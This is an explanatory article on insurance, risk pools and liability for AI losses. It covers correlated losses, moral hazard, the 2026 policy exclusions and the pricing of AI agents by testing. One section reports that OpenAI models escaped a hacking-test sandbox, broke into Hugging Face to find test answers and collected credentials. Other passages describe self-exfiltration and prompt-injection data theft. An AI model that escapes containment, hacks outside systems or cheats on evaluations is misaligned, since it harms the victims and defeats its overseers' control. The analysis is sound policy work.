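# Insurance and risk pools for catastrophic AI risk

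## How insurance spreads risk and changes behaviour

Insurance exchanges a large, uncertain cost for a small, certain one. A policyholder pays a fixed premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a defined loss if it happens. Merchants have insured cargoes in roughly the modern way since the fourteenth century, and companies now insure against fires, lawsuits and computer break-ins. Losses from artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer candidate for insurance. Some are small and have already happened, as when an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour it. Others are still hypothetical. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon, or that brought down a power grid, could do more damage than the company that built it could ever pay for. Insurers, officials and AI researchers disagree about whether private insurance, industry pools or state guarantees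 can cover losses of that size, and about whether being insured would make AI companies more careful or less. Both questions depend on fairly old ideas in insurance economics.

### Pooling and capital

A firm with a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million cannot sensibly budget for the loss, because in most years it loses nothing and in a bad year the loss may bankrupt it. Risk pooling uses contributions from all the members to pay for the losses of a few. A pool of a thousand such firms should expect ten losses a year, or $100 million. Suppose the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's accident makes no other firm's more likely. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is then √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million, or about $31 million. That is 31% of the expected total, and it would fall to 3% with a hundred times as many firms, so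 a larger pool can predict its yearly losses more accurately.

The expected loss comes to $100,000 per firm, but an insurer that charged only that would not last long, because in about four years out of ten there would be more than ten claims. So the insurer also holds capital, a cushion of its own money against bad years. Regulators prescribe a minimum. The typical standard, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is enough to absorb a loss so bad that it has only a one-in-200 chance of happening within the year. (Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. His many co-authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI laboratories.)

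In a one-in-200 year, the thousand firms make nineteen claims totalling $190 million, which is $90 million more than the average. Whoever supplies that $90 million wants a return, which the policyholders pay. A premium therefore has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and profit, and this cost of capital.

### When one cause hits every policy

Now suppose that the thousand losses have a single cause. With 1% probability it strikes all the firms in the same year, and otherwise nobody loses anything. Each firm's risk is the same as before, and the expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance of having to pay $10 billion in one year.

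| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed above the expected loss | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $7 million | $792 million |
| Premium per firm, before expenses and profit | $107,000 | $892,000 |

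The 8% return that investors want is an invented figure. A different figure would change the last two rows, but the firms would still pay several times more for the same protection, or the insurer would decline to sell it.

The cause does not have to hit everybody for this to matter. If the losses of any two firms have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is already about $104 million, more than three times the independent figure. Adding members then hardly helps. However large the pool, its standard deviation stays at about the size of the expected loss. (The one-in-200 standard also has an awkward blind spot. If the shared cause struck with a probability of 0.4% instead of 1%, the one-in-200 loss would be zero, and an insurer with no capital at all would meet a test that looked only at that number.)

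Accumulation risk is the insurers' term for the risk that one event will lead many policyholders to claim at once, and they have reason to look for it in AI. Many businesses build their products on the same few general-purpose models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at the same time.

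So far every claim has been the same size, but real losses vary. Some kinds have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size goes up. In another invented example, an extreme one, a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as rare. The part of any loss between $1 billion and $10 billion then costs an insurer as much, on average, as the part between $10 billion and $100 billion, or the part between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average loss is infinite unless there is an upper limit on losses. With a thin tail, the highest ranges add almost nothing to the price of insurance.

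A heavy tail also makes an insurer's past claims a poor guide to future losses. Decades of claims may include none of the events that make up most of the true cost, so an insurer that sets prices from its own records will charge too little until one of these events occurs. It can protect itself with a limit, the most that a policy will ever pay. Losses above the limit fall on the policyholder, its victims or the state.

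### Who pays which layer

Insurers rarely carry a large risk alone. They split it by size into layers, which together form what the trade calls a tower. Suppose a firm bears the first $1 million of any loss as its deductible, insurer A pays the next $9 million, and insurer B pays whatever falls between $10 million and $50 million. A loss of $35 million then costs the firm $1 million, A $9 million and B $25 million. A loss of $80 million costs the firm $31 million, which is the $1 million deductible plus the $30 million above B's layer.

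B may have bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer has taken half of B's layer, B's share of the $35 million loss drops to $12.5 million. Reinsurers pool risks across countries and kinds of disaster. Pooling works because a hurricane in Florida does not make an earthquake in Japan more likely, but it works less well when policyholders in both places depend on the same software.

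Trout and colleagues estimate that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers and reinsurers without exceeding what they can pay. As a rule of thumb, they call risks of losses above roughly $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them almost uninsurable without government support.

Insurers and writers on AI policy tend to mean different things by "catastrophic". To insurers it means a rare loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more; Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets the threshold at $100 million. Writers on AI policy mostly use it for societal-scale harm, such as a biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or an AI system that nobody can bring back under control. An insurer that offers catastrophe cover for AI and a policy researcher who calls for it can easily be talking about sums that differ by a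 factor of five hundred.

### What cover does to the people who buy it

The arithmetic above uses a fixed 1%, but in practice the figure depends on which firms buy cover and what they do afterwards.

Suppose that half of the thousand firms are careful and have a 0.5% yearly chance of the $10 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges every firm the average expected loss, $100,000. That is twice a careful firm's expected loss, so some careful firms drop out. The remaining firms' claims now average more than $100,000, so the insurer raises its price and more careful firms leave. In the worst case, only the careless firms stay insured, at $150,000 each. This is called adverse selection. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a law requiring every firm to buy cover eliminates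 it. Careful firms still subsidise careless ones, however, unless the insurer learns to tell them apart.

Moral hazard means that buyers have less incentive to take care once they are insured, because someone else bears the loss. This can happen without bad faith. For example, a company insured against fire may put off sprinkler maintenance in a year when money is short.

Insurers can encourage policyholders to reduce risk in several ways. A deductible leaves part of each loss with the policyholder, and a risk-based premium falls when the policyholder becomes safer. An insurer can also inspect the premises or monitor the activity, make cover conditional on particular safeguards, refuse a claim when the policyholder has broken those conditions, or refuse to insure a bad risk. For example, the specialist insurer of American nuclear plants sends engineers to inspect them and bases part of the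 premium on what they find.

Monitoring can reduce both adverse selection and moral hazard. Trout (2025) cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who could let their insurer track their driving in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and they became about 30% safer once monitored. Car insurance is an easy case because insurers can learn from millions of drivers and many accidents. Even Trout (2024), who supports compulsory AI cover, accepts that such tools reduce moral hazard without removing it, because monitoring costs money and models of rare events have limits.

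### A precaution worth $1 billion

Insurance can improve a firm's incentives mainly because an uninsured firm cannot pay more than it owns for the harm it does. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof who cannot pay the damages that a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Its corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage.

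A hypothetical example at a scale relevant to AI shows how large the effect can be. A firm has $20 billion in assets, and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A precaution costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

The precaution saves society an expected 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is more than three times its cost. It saves the uninsured firm only 0.5% of the $20 billion that the firm can lose, or $100 million a year, so the firm does not take it.

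If the firm has full cover at a flat premium, one that stays the same whatever it does, an accident no longer costs it anything. The precaution is then worth nothing to the firm, rather than $100 million. Deductibles work best for losses that happen often, and one would help very little here. If the firm had to bear the first $1 billion of the loss, the precaution would save it 0.5% of that, or $5 million a year, against a cost of $300 million.

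A firm has more reason to take the precaution if doing so lowers its premium. With $40 billion of cover, an insurer that charges the expected claim will charge $400 million a year without the precaution and $200 million with it. The firm therefore saves $200 million in premium, and the lower risk to its own $20 billion is worth another $100 million. The total of $300 million just covers the cost of the precaution. With more cover, the firm gains by taking the precaution, and at full cover the premium saving equals the whole $1 billion reduction in expected annual losses.

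| The firm's position | Yearly value to the firm of the precaution |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million |
| $100 billion of cover, flat premium | $95 million |
| Full cover, flat premium | nothing |
| $40 billion of cover, premium tied to the precaution | $300 million |
| Full cover, premium tied to the precaution | $1 billion |

The second row follows a point in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005). With $100 billion of flat-rate cover, the accident still bankrupts the firm, as it would without cover, so the usual moral hazard does not arise. The firm's incentive weakens only because it has paid a $1 billion premium and now has $19 billion to lose instead of $20 billion. A flat premium therefore removes the incentive altogether only if the firm has full cover or the law caps its liability at the amount of its insurance.

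The example rests on several assumptions, most of them Shavell's. The firm cares only about average outcomes, not about risk itself. Courts hold it liable for the whole harm however careful it was, and can collect everything it owns. The insurer charges the expected claim, with nothing added for expenses or capital, and has enough money to pay. Neither the cost of the precaution nor the premium tied to it reduces the assets that victims could seize (counting that premium would raise the break-even cover by less than $1 billion). Most important, the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution.

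The result depends mostly on that last assumption. In Shavell's 1986 model, requiring firms to buy full cover leads them to take the right amount of care when insurers can observe care, and none when they cannot. Shavell argued in the later paper that when insurers cannot observe care, requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets may do better than requiring them to insure, because it does not dull anyone's incentives. But an asset requirement shuts out firms with less money, including some whose business would do more good than harm.

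A premium also affects whether a firm enters a business. Before the precaution, the invented firm's product causes $2 billion of expected harm a year, but the firm expects to pay only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. If the product earned $1 billion a year, the firm would go ahead, and society would be worse off by $1 billion. A full-cover premium of $2 billion would stop it, even if the premium were flat. An insurer that is very bad at judging care can therefore still do some good by charging roughly the right amount for the activity as a whole.

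The firm will not buy this insurance voluntarily. Cover of $40 billion at $400 million a year would cost it twice the $200 million that it expects to lose uninsured, and would not save it from bankruptcy. Most of the cover would protect other people. Shavell proved more generally that a risk-neutral firm whose assets are less than it could owe buys no liability insurance, and that a risk-averse firm buys none if its assets are low enough. Where the potential harm far exceeds the firm's assets, insurance that makes the firm more careful probably has to be compulsory.

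The size of the cover is another difficulty. The break-even point in the example, $40 billion, is close to the most that private insurers could pay, and the capital behind such a policy would be expensive. A premium that included the cost of capital would be well above $400 million. If the insurer gave the firm full credit for the precaution, the higher premium would also mean a larger discount, so somewhat less cover might be enough. But the firm, and anyone lobbying for it, would fight a premium high enough to create the right incentive.

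### The net regulatory effect

Insurance can therefore make policyholders more or less careful. Trout defines the net regulatory effect as the reduction in harm, compared with liability alone, when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates.

The invented firm can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose it already spends $50 million a year on a cheaper safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster from 1.5% to 1%. Uninsured, it keeps the safeguard, because this reduces its expected loss by $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion). If it has full cover at a flat premium, it drops the safeguard, and expected harm rises from $2 billion to $3 billion a year. If the insurance pays the same claims but the premium is tied to both measures, the firm keeps the safeguard and adds the $300 million precaution, and expected harm falls to $1 billion a year.

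Under Trout's framework, the effect of insurance on an industry depends on how distorted incentives were before insurance arrived and on whether insurers are able and willing to correct them. Sources of distortion include judgment-proofness, overconfident founders and a race for market share. He expects the most from insurance against rare, severe accidents that hurt third parties, because bystanders, unlike customers, cannot respond to a dangerous product by refusing to buy it. Applying the model to AI developers leads him to recommend compulsory cover, a conclusion that needs more scrutiny than the framework does because his employer sells AI insurance.

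Evidence from other fields is mixed. One study found strong signs of moral hazard among insured drivers. Insurance against frequent, small pollution sometimes seems to have increased harm, while insurance against severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced it. The storage tank evidence is only partly encouraging for AI, because inspectors know what a leak is and how to look for one, and it is less clear whether anyone can inspect an AI system in a comparable way.

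Insurers can also reduce their claims without reducing harm. A liability insurer pays for successful lawsuits, so helping a client hide damaging records may save it as much money as helping the client avoid the accident. Critics of cyber insurance say that insurers have done something similar in that market. Trout regards this as the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. He favours strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was careless, partly because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvring.

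### Losses with nobody left to pay

Some AI researchers think that advanced systems could cause human extinction. Insurance cannot cover that risk, because there would be no victims to compensate and no insurer to compensate them. It would also fail to encourage prevention beforehand. Insurers charge for claims they may have to pay, and nobody could claim for extinction, so a profit-seeking insurer would add nothing to the premium for it. The premium would therefore give the insured firm no reason to prevent extinction. A state guarantee does not solve the problem. As *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning that they could not be made to pay.

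An insurer can cover a smaller accident with the same causes as a catastrophe. Trout gives the example of a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Such an accident would have victims and costs, and could lead to a claim. If the containment measures that would prevent it would also make a far worse loss of control less likely, then tying the premium to those measures reduces both risks, even though the policy covers only one. Trout and colleagues say only that covering risks correlated with extinction "may help control them".

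Insuring smaller harms reduces catastrophic risk only if the precautions that prevent those harms also make a catastrophe less likely. A developer might find a cheap fix that stops a model from committing ordinary fraud but does nothing about its ability to escape. The premium would then fall while the larger danger remained. Even if the same precautions worked equally well against both, the incentive to take them would be too small, because the premium reflects only the insurable harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making up the shortfall by adding punitive damages for harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones, which would require courts and juries to estimate the correlation.

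## What the insurance market covers and excludes in 2026

An insurer can tie a premium to an AI precaution only if its policy takes AI into account, and most policies in force in 2026 do not. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI risk is in policies that neither name AI nor exclude it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Under this "silent cover", as the industry calls it, insurers may have to pay for losses caused by an AI system, even though they wrote the policies for other risks and charged nothing for AI.

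### Silent cover, policy by policy

A company usually buys several policies, each for a different kind of claim. General liability insurance pays when the company injures somebody, damages their property, or harms them through what it publishes, such as a defamatory advertisement. Professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions, pays for mistakes in work for clients. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or regulators take action against the people who run the company. Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer break-ins and leaked data.

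AI losses can fall under general liability, professional, directors' or cyber policies, but they rarely fit any of them well. A National Law Review article describes the arguments an insurer could raise. General liability policies cover an "occurrence", meaning an accident, and an insurer may dispute that an AI system's harmful decision was one. Professional policies cover professional services, and an insurer may argue that a consultant who merely passed on a chatbot's answer was not exercising professional judgment. Shareholders might sue a board that ignored a biased algorithm, and the article predicts early litigation over whether directors' policies cover such suits. Cyber insurance looks like the closest fit, but many insurers are already adding exclusions for algorithmic bias and tampering with models.

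One event can also fall under more than one policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fake video of an executive that tricks an employee into transferring money. A deepfake policy may pay for the response to the fraud, but whether the employer recovers the money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy.

Under silent cover, a firm's premium doesn't vary with its AI risk, so the insurer has no reason to ask how thoroughly the firm tests its chatbot until somebody makes a claim.

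### What the exclusions remove

In 2025 three American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Berkley's version, which would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where a product merely contains it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would probably become more common. It wanted the option of using its exclusion but said it had "no plans to implement" it.

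The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the policy forms that most American commercial insurers use. It published a set of standard generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and the three for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions to its policies.

| ISO form | What it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
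|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products already sold and jobs already finished |

The words "arising out of" make the exclusion in CG 40 47 broad. A builder who used AI for just one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project if the estimate contributed to it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts this wording with narrower exclusions that apply only to claims "for" a particular loss. It also advises policyholders to worry more, for now, about older exclusions for data, technology or professional services, which an insurer could invoke against an AI claim without mentioning AI.

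Trade articles often cite a count of 2,369 AI exclusions across 49 states. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, traces the number to Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance seller. Trades Coverage searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none a year earlier.

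Bloomberg Law describes all 2,369 records as exclusions for general liability policies, but the search also returned umbrella, package and professional policies. Each record shows that an insurer has filed wording in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in forty states presumably accounts for forty records. It could then attach the exclusion to every policy it sells or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April, but these filings don't show that the exclusion is on any policies. AIG says that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, so even a large insurer's filing is little evidence of its plans.

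It is unclear how many insurers are adopting the forms. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write them, did not know when Jergler (2026) interviewed him for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that the number would become clear only as companies renewed their policies. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would see an opportunity to charge extra for AI cover instead of excluding it. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own.

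### A retreat or an overdue correction

Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage business of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He argued that it would leave companies less certain of their cover and cause more disputes, and said that Marsh would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed such exclusions. The companies most exposed are ordinary users of AI, who may not notice a new exclusion in their renewal documents. Rosanes adds that they cannot easily replace the lost cover. Companies could buy separate cyber insurance when ISO took cyber risk out of general liability policies, but he reports no equivalent "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) for generative AI. However, Leung and colleagues list AI liability cover for small businesses that HSB, a Munich Re company, launched in March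 2026, so the gap may be starting to close.

Lam defends the exclusions because they let an insurer leave out a risk it has not priced and still sell the rest of the policy. Without that option, he says, the insurer may refuse to cover the company at all.

Both men have a commercial interest, since Marsh earns its money by arranging cover and Verisk supplies insurers with the forms. Lam is right that nobody priced silent AI cover, and charging for it separately is the only way to make the premium depend on how a firm uses AI. But an exclusion corrects the price only if the firm can buy the cover back. Otherwise the firm bears the loss itself, which may make a solvent firm more careful, but a firm too small to pay will leave the people it injures without compensation. Broad exclusions are also harder to defend as a correction than narrow ones. CG 40 48 excludes a recognisable new risk, defamation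 by a chatbot or image generator, whereas an exclusion for any use of AI also removes cover for many ordinary accidents.

### What the specialist policies pay for

Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses and sets the terms on which the insurer pays for them. Leung and colleagues count fourteen such products, four of which illustrate the range.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest reported limit |
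|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | A model that performs worse than its seller guaranteed to customers | $50 million |
| Armilla, since April 2025 | Liability for AI errors, including invented facts; it also sells a product warranty | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), since July 2025 | Liability for the failures of AI agents, with cover linked to the company's own audit standard | $50 million |
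| Testudo, since January 2026 | AI liability, mainly for mid-sized companies | none listed |

The oldest of these policies is aiSure, from the reinsurer Munich Re. If a software company guarantees a bank that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, the rate might fall to 85% as criminals change their methods and the model's training data go out of date. The software company then owes the bank whatever the guarantee promised, and Munich Re covers that debt. Munich Re pays when measured performance falls short of the guarantee, so nobody has to prove negligence. A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, presumably referring to aiSure.

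The other three are start-ups that design and sell policies while established insurers put up the money. Armilla's backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital. Sellers of AI policies often base their terms on tests of the customer's system.

These policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law, which does not name the insurers, reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion would leave very little covered, because nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer. Definitions of AI also vary between policies, and a policy may cover the buyer's current system but not a more autonomous one that replaces it before the policy expires.

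The limits are small compared with the claims AI companies could face. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a single false statement in an AI search summary. That is over twice the highest limit in the table, $50 million. Trout and colleagues classify losses as societal-scale starting at $50 billion, a thousand times that limit. A large buyer can stack several insurers' policies into a tower, but the total cover available is still limited. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

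Insurers hold back for reasons beyond the size of potential losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but in his view it cannot price the accumulation risk from a fault in a widely used model.

Stated demand for modest AI cover is high. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. However, the survey was commissioned by the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, and respondents were not committing to buy anything. Demand was strongest among firms with high exposure and a history of serious AI failures, which Jia and colleagues take as a possible sign of adverse selection. They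 expect insurers to be reluctant to offer high limits, as insurers were in the early years of cyber insurance.

### A map of 55 threats

In a study first issued in May 2026 and revised in June, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: the fourteen AI products, six ordinary kinds of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently marked each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmatively covered, silent, excluded, or without a public position, using company web pages, regulatory filings and the trade press. Language models helped them find sources, but people made every decision. Where a disagreement persisted, they chose the more cautious mark.

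| Mark | Combinations | Share of those with a public position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

Leung and colleagues call the 52.7% an upper bound because they count a risk such as invented facts as covered if an insurer's web page says it is, whatever the contract says. The mix of items also affects the figure, since more than half of the 26 are products that insurers designed for AI. And every combination counts equally, whether it describes a start-up with a handful of customers or a kind of policy that millions of businesses hold. That is probably why only 27.5% of the positions are silent, while Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is under silent cover.

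The counts for individual products need the same caution. AIUC covers the most threats, 44 of the 55, and Munich Re's guarantee covers only 12, but the guarantee may well be easier to collect on. The ISO exclusions are counted as applying to only three threats because the coders included only those that the published wording plainly captures. A literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude far more. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional policies removes 39 threats from cover.

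The study uses these marks to sort losses into four classes. The first consists of losses that several insurers already cover, namely those from invented facts, copyright infringement, leaked data and models that deteriorate. The second consists of losses for which a company can at best hope for silent cover, such as those caused by employees using AI tools without permission. The third consists of losses that particular insurers exclude, though other insurers will cover many of them.

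The last class contains three quite different risks that lie outside conventional private insurance. The first is an AI agent that can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker can steal the data by hiding instructions in the material, and the study recommends redesigning the agent before insuring it. The second is lying to investors about AI, which liability policies would not cover anyway because the lie is deliberate. The third, and the only new one, is the dependence of many companies on a few underlying models. No public product in the study covers the losses that would accumulate across insurers if one of those models failed. This accumulation problem is the only systemic threat on the list. The catalogue comes largely from lists that computer security specialists maintain, so it is a better guide to insurance for businesses that use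 AI than to insurance for the disasters that most worry AI researchers.

### What AI developers carry themselves

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors in its 2026 IPO filing that even the "insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warned that it may be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all" (quoted in a second National Law Review article).

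Such a warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list every risk they can think of in a share prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding one. The passage also does not estimate the loss or the industry's capacity. The warning is consistent with what Trout and colleagues say about the largest losses, but does not independently confirm it.

Press reports put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even at the lower figure, which is thirty times a $50 billion loss, the company might be unable to pay damages for a loss of that size. Its value rests on expected profits, which a catastrophe would reduce just as victims sought compensation.

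Developers already pay for some losses themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, summarising a Financial Times report of October 2025, says OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had received from investors. Anthropic was using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

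Self-insurance leaves the whole loss with the developer, so it creates no moral hazard as long as the developer can pay. But it doesn't pool the risk, and no outsider with money at stake examines the developer's systems. Even a small policy from an outside insurer has some value as evidence that such an examination took place.

Insurance can also discourage a developer from recording its failures. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors because the company had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's new voluntary accord. He meant this to give the accord some force, but it would also give executives a reason to keep such problems out of writing.

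### The Hugging Face break-in as an insurance claim

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a test environment, where their only link to the internet was a tool for installing software. The models found an unknown flaw in the tool, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) says that they took three partial sets of solutions, which were for a different test. They also collected passwords and access keys. Hugging Face contained the break-in on its own and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 log entries.

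Companies rarely publish their insurance policies, so outsiders have to infer from common wordings which ones would pay. Hugging Face probably has the simpler claim. Cyber policies typically pay for investigating a break-in, restoring systems and notifying anyone whose data leaked. They usually require unauthorised access to the policyholder's computers, which plainly occurred. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* treats it as an open question whether an autonomous agent's act counts as a covered event. That doubt seems small for the victim, unless the policy defines an attack as the work of a person or requires malicious intent.

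The date of the loss is harder to determine. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. If the policy treats related intrusions as one event, the loss may have begun two months before the main attack, possibly in an earlier policy year. The insurer might also ask whether anyone at Hugging Face noticed the probing and failed to report it.

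General liability insurance would probably pay nothing for an incident of this kind, even without the new AI exclusions, because under standard American policy forms, electronic data is not tangible property. The AI exclusions that matter here are those in cyber, professional and directors' policies.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* notes that the main American computer crime statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. A negligence claim fits better, since the company chose to run the models without filters in an environment that failed to hold them. Hugging Face could bring that claim, or its insurer could after paying. Several of OpenAI's policies might then come into play, assuming that it holds them:

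- Professional cover for technology companies pays for failures in services to customers. Hugging Face was not the customer for this test, so the insurer would have a reasonable argument for refusing.
- The liability part of a cyber policy pays when weak security in the policyholder's own network harms others. That describes the escape fairly well. The insurer might reply that switching off the filters was deliberate, and OpenAI would answer that it intended a test and not a burglary.
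- A specialist AI policy limited to a declared model and purpose might be the least likely to pay, because a model attacking outside companies with its filters off is hardly being used as declared.

Others may also have claims. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform. That customer might claim on its own cyber policy and blame either Modal or OpenAI.

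The insured loss was probably modest, judging by what the models took, and ordinary cyber policies could absorb it. If the same escape had reached a thousand companies, their insurers would have received a thousand claims at about the same time. Each claim might have been affordable on its own, but the insurers would all have tried to recover their money from one developer, whose reported cover for new AI risks in 2025 was about $300 million, or $300,000 per victim.

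## Pricing AI agents by testing them

Insurers have too few AI claims to base prices on. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test each agent before covering it and use its failure rate in place of a claims history. Four of them work for AIUC, two as founders. AIUC tests, certifies and insures agents, so it would gain if other insurers accepted the method.

### Why past claims go stale

More claims will come in, but many will involve systems that customers no longer use. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that a coding agent can finish without human help is doubling about every four months. If that continues, agents at the end of a one-year policy will be able to finish tasks eight times as long as agents could at the start. A two-year-old claim would involve an agent that could only finish tasks one sixty-fourth as long as current agents can. Lawsuits can also take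 years to resolve, and many end in private settlements.

Claims tables also average over firms that should pay different premiums. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues cite, researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. An insurer that relied on industry-wide claims would charge all these companies the same premium, which invites adverse selection.

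### From a failure rate to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms make up the expected loss: what a failure costs, how often one happens per use, and how much the customer uses the agent. The next three adjust it.

Before filling in any numbers, the underwriter (the person who decides whether to offer cover and on what terms) has to establish what the agent does. This includes whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and whether a person can stop it. An agent that summarises documents for a law firm and one that trades shares for a broker could cause very different losses, even if both run on the same model with the same filters.

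The underwriter then audits the safeguards, including the agent's access to data, its activity logs, and the firm's ability to undo a bad update. One quick check is the "rule of two", which says an agent should do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and either send messages out or make important changes. Audits are useful because underwriters may overestimate how well firms manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses told the consultancy Deloitte that they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

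Insurers can get most of the numbers they need to price an AI agent from two kinds of test. A performance evaluation gives the agent realistic tasks under ordinary conditions and counts its failures to estimate the probability of failure. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how much damage they can make it do, which helps estimate the most severe losses. Where several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others spread the error. Insurers can often estimate the typical cost of a failure from older claims, since a leaked customer record costs about the same whether a person or a chatbot leaked it.

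The system and sector terms adjust for features whose effect on risk is hard to measure. Some designs, for example, keep an agent's instructions strictly separate from the material it reads, so that hidden commands in an email cannot take control of it. Others only scan the email for suspicious wording, which a clever attacker can get around. Trout and colleagues want the price to reflect this difference. They note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for very good security. They also want a points score for agents, modelled on the one American property insurers use to rate a town's fire protection.

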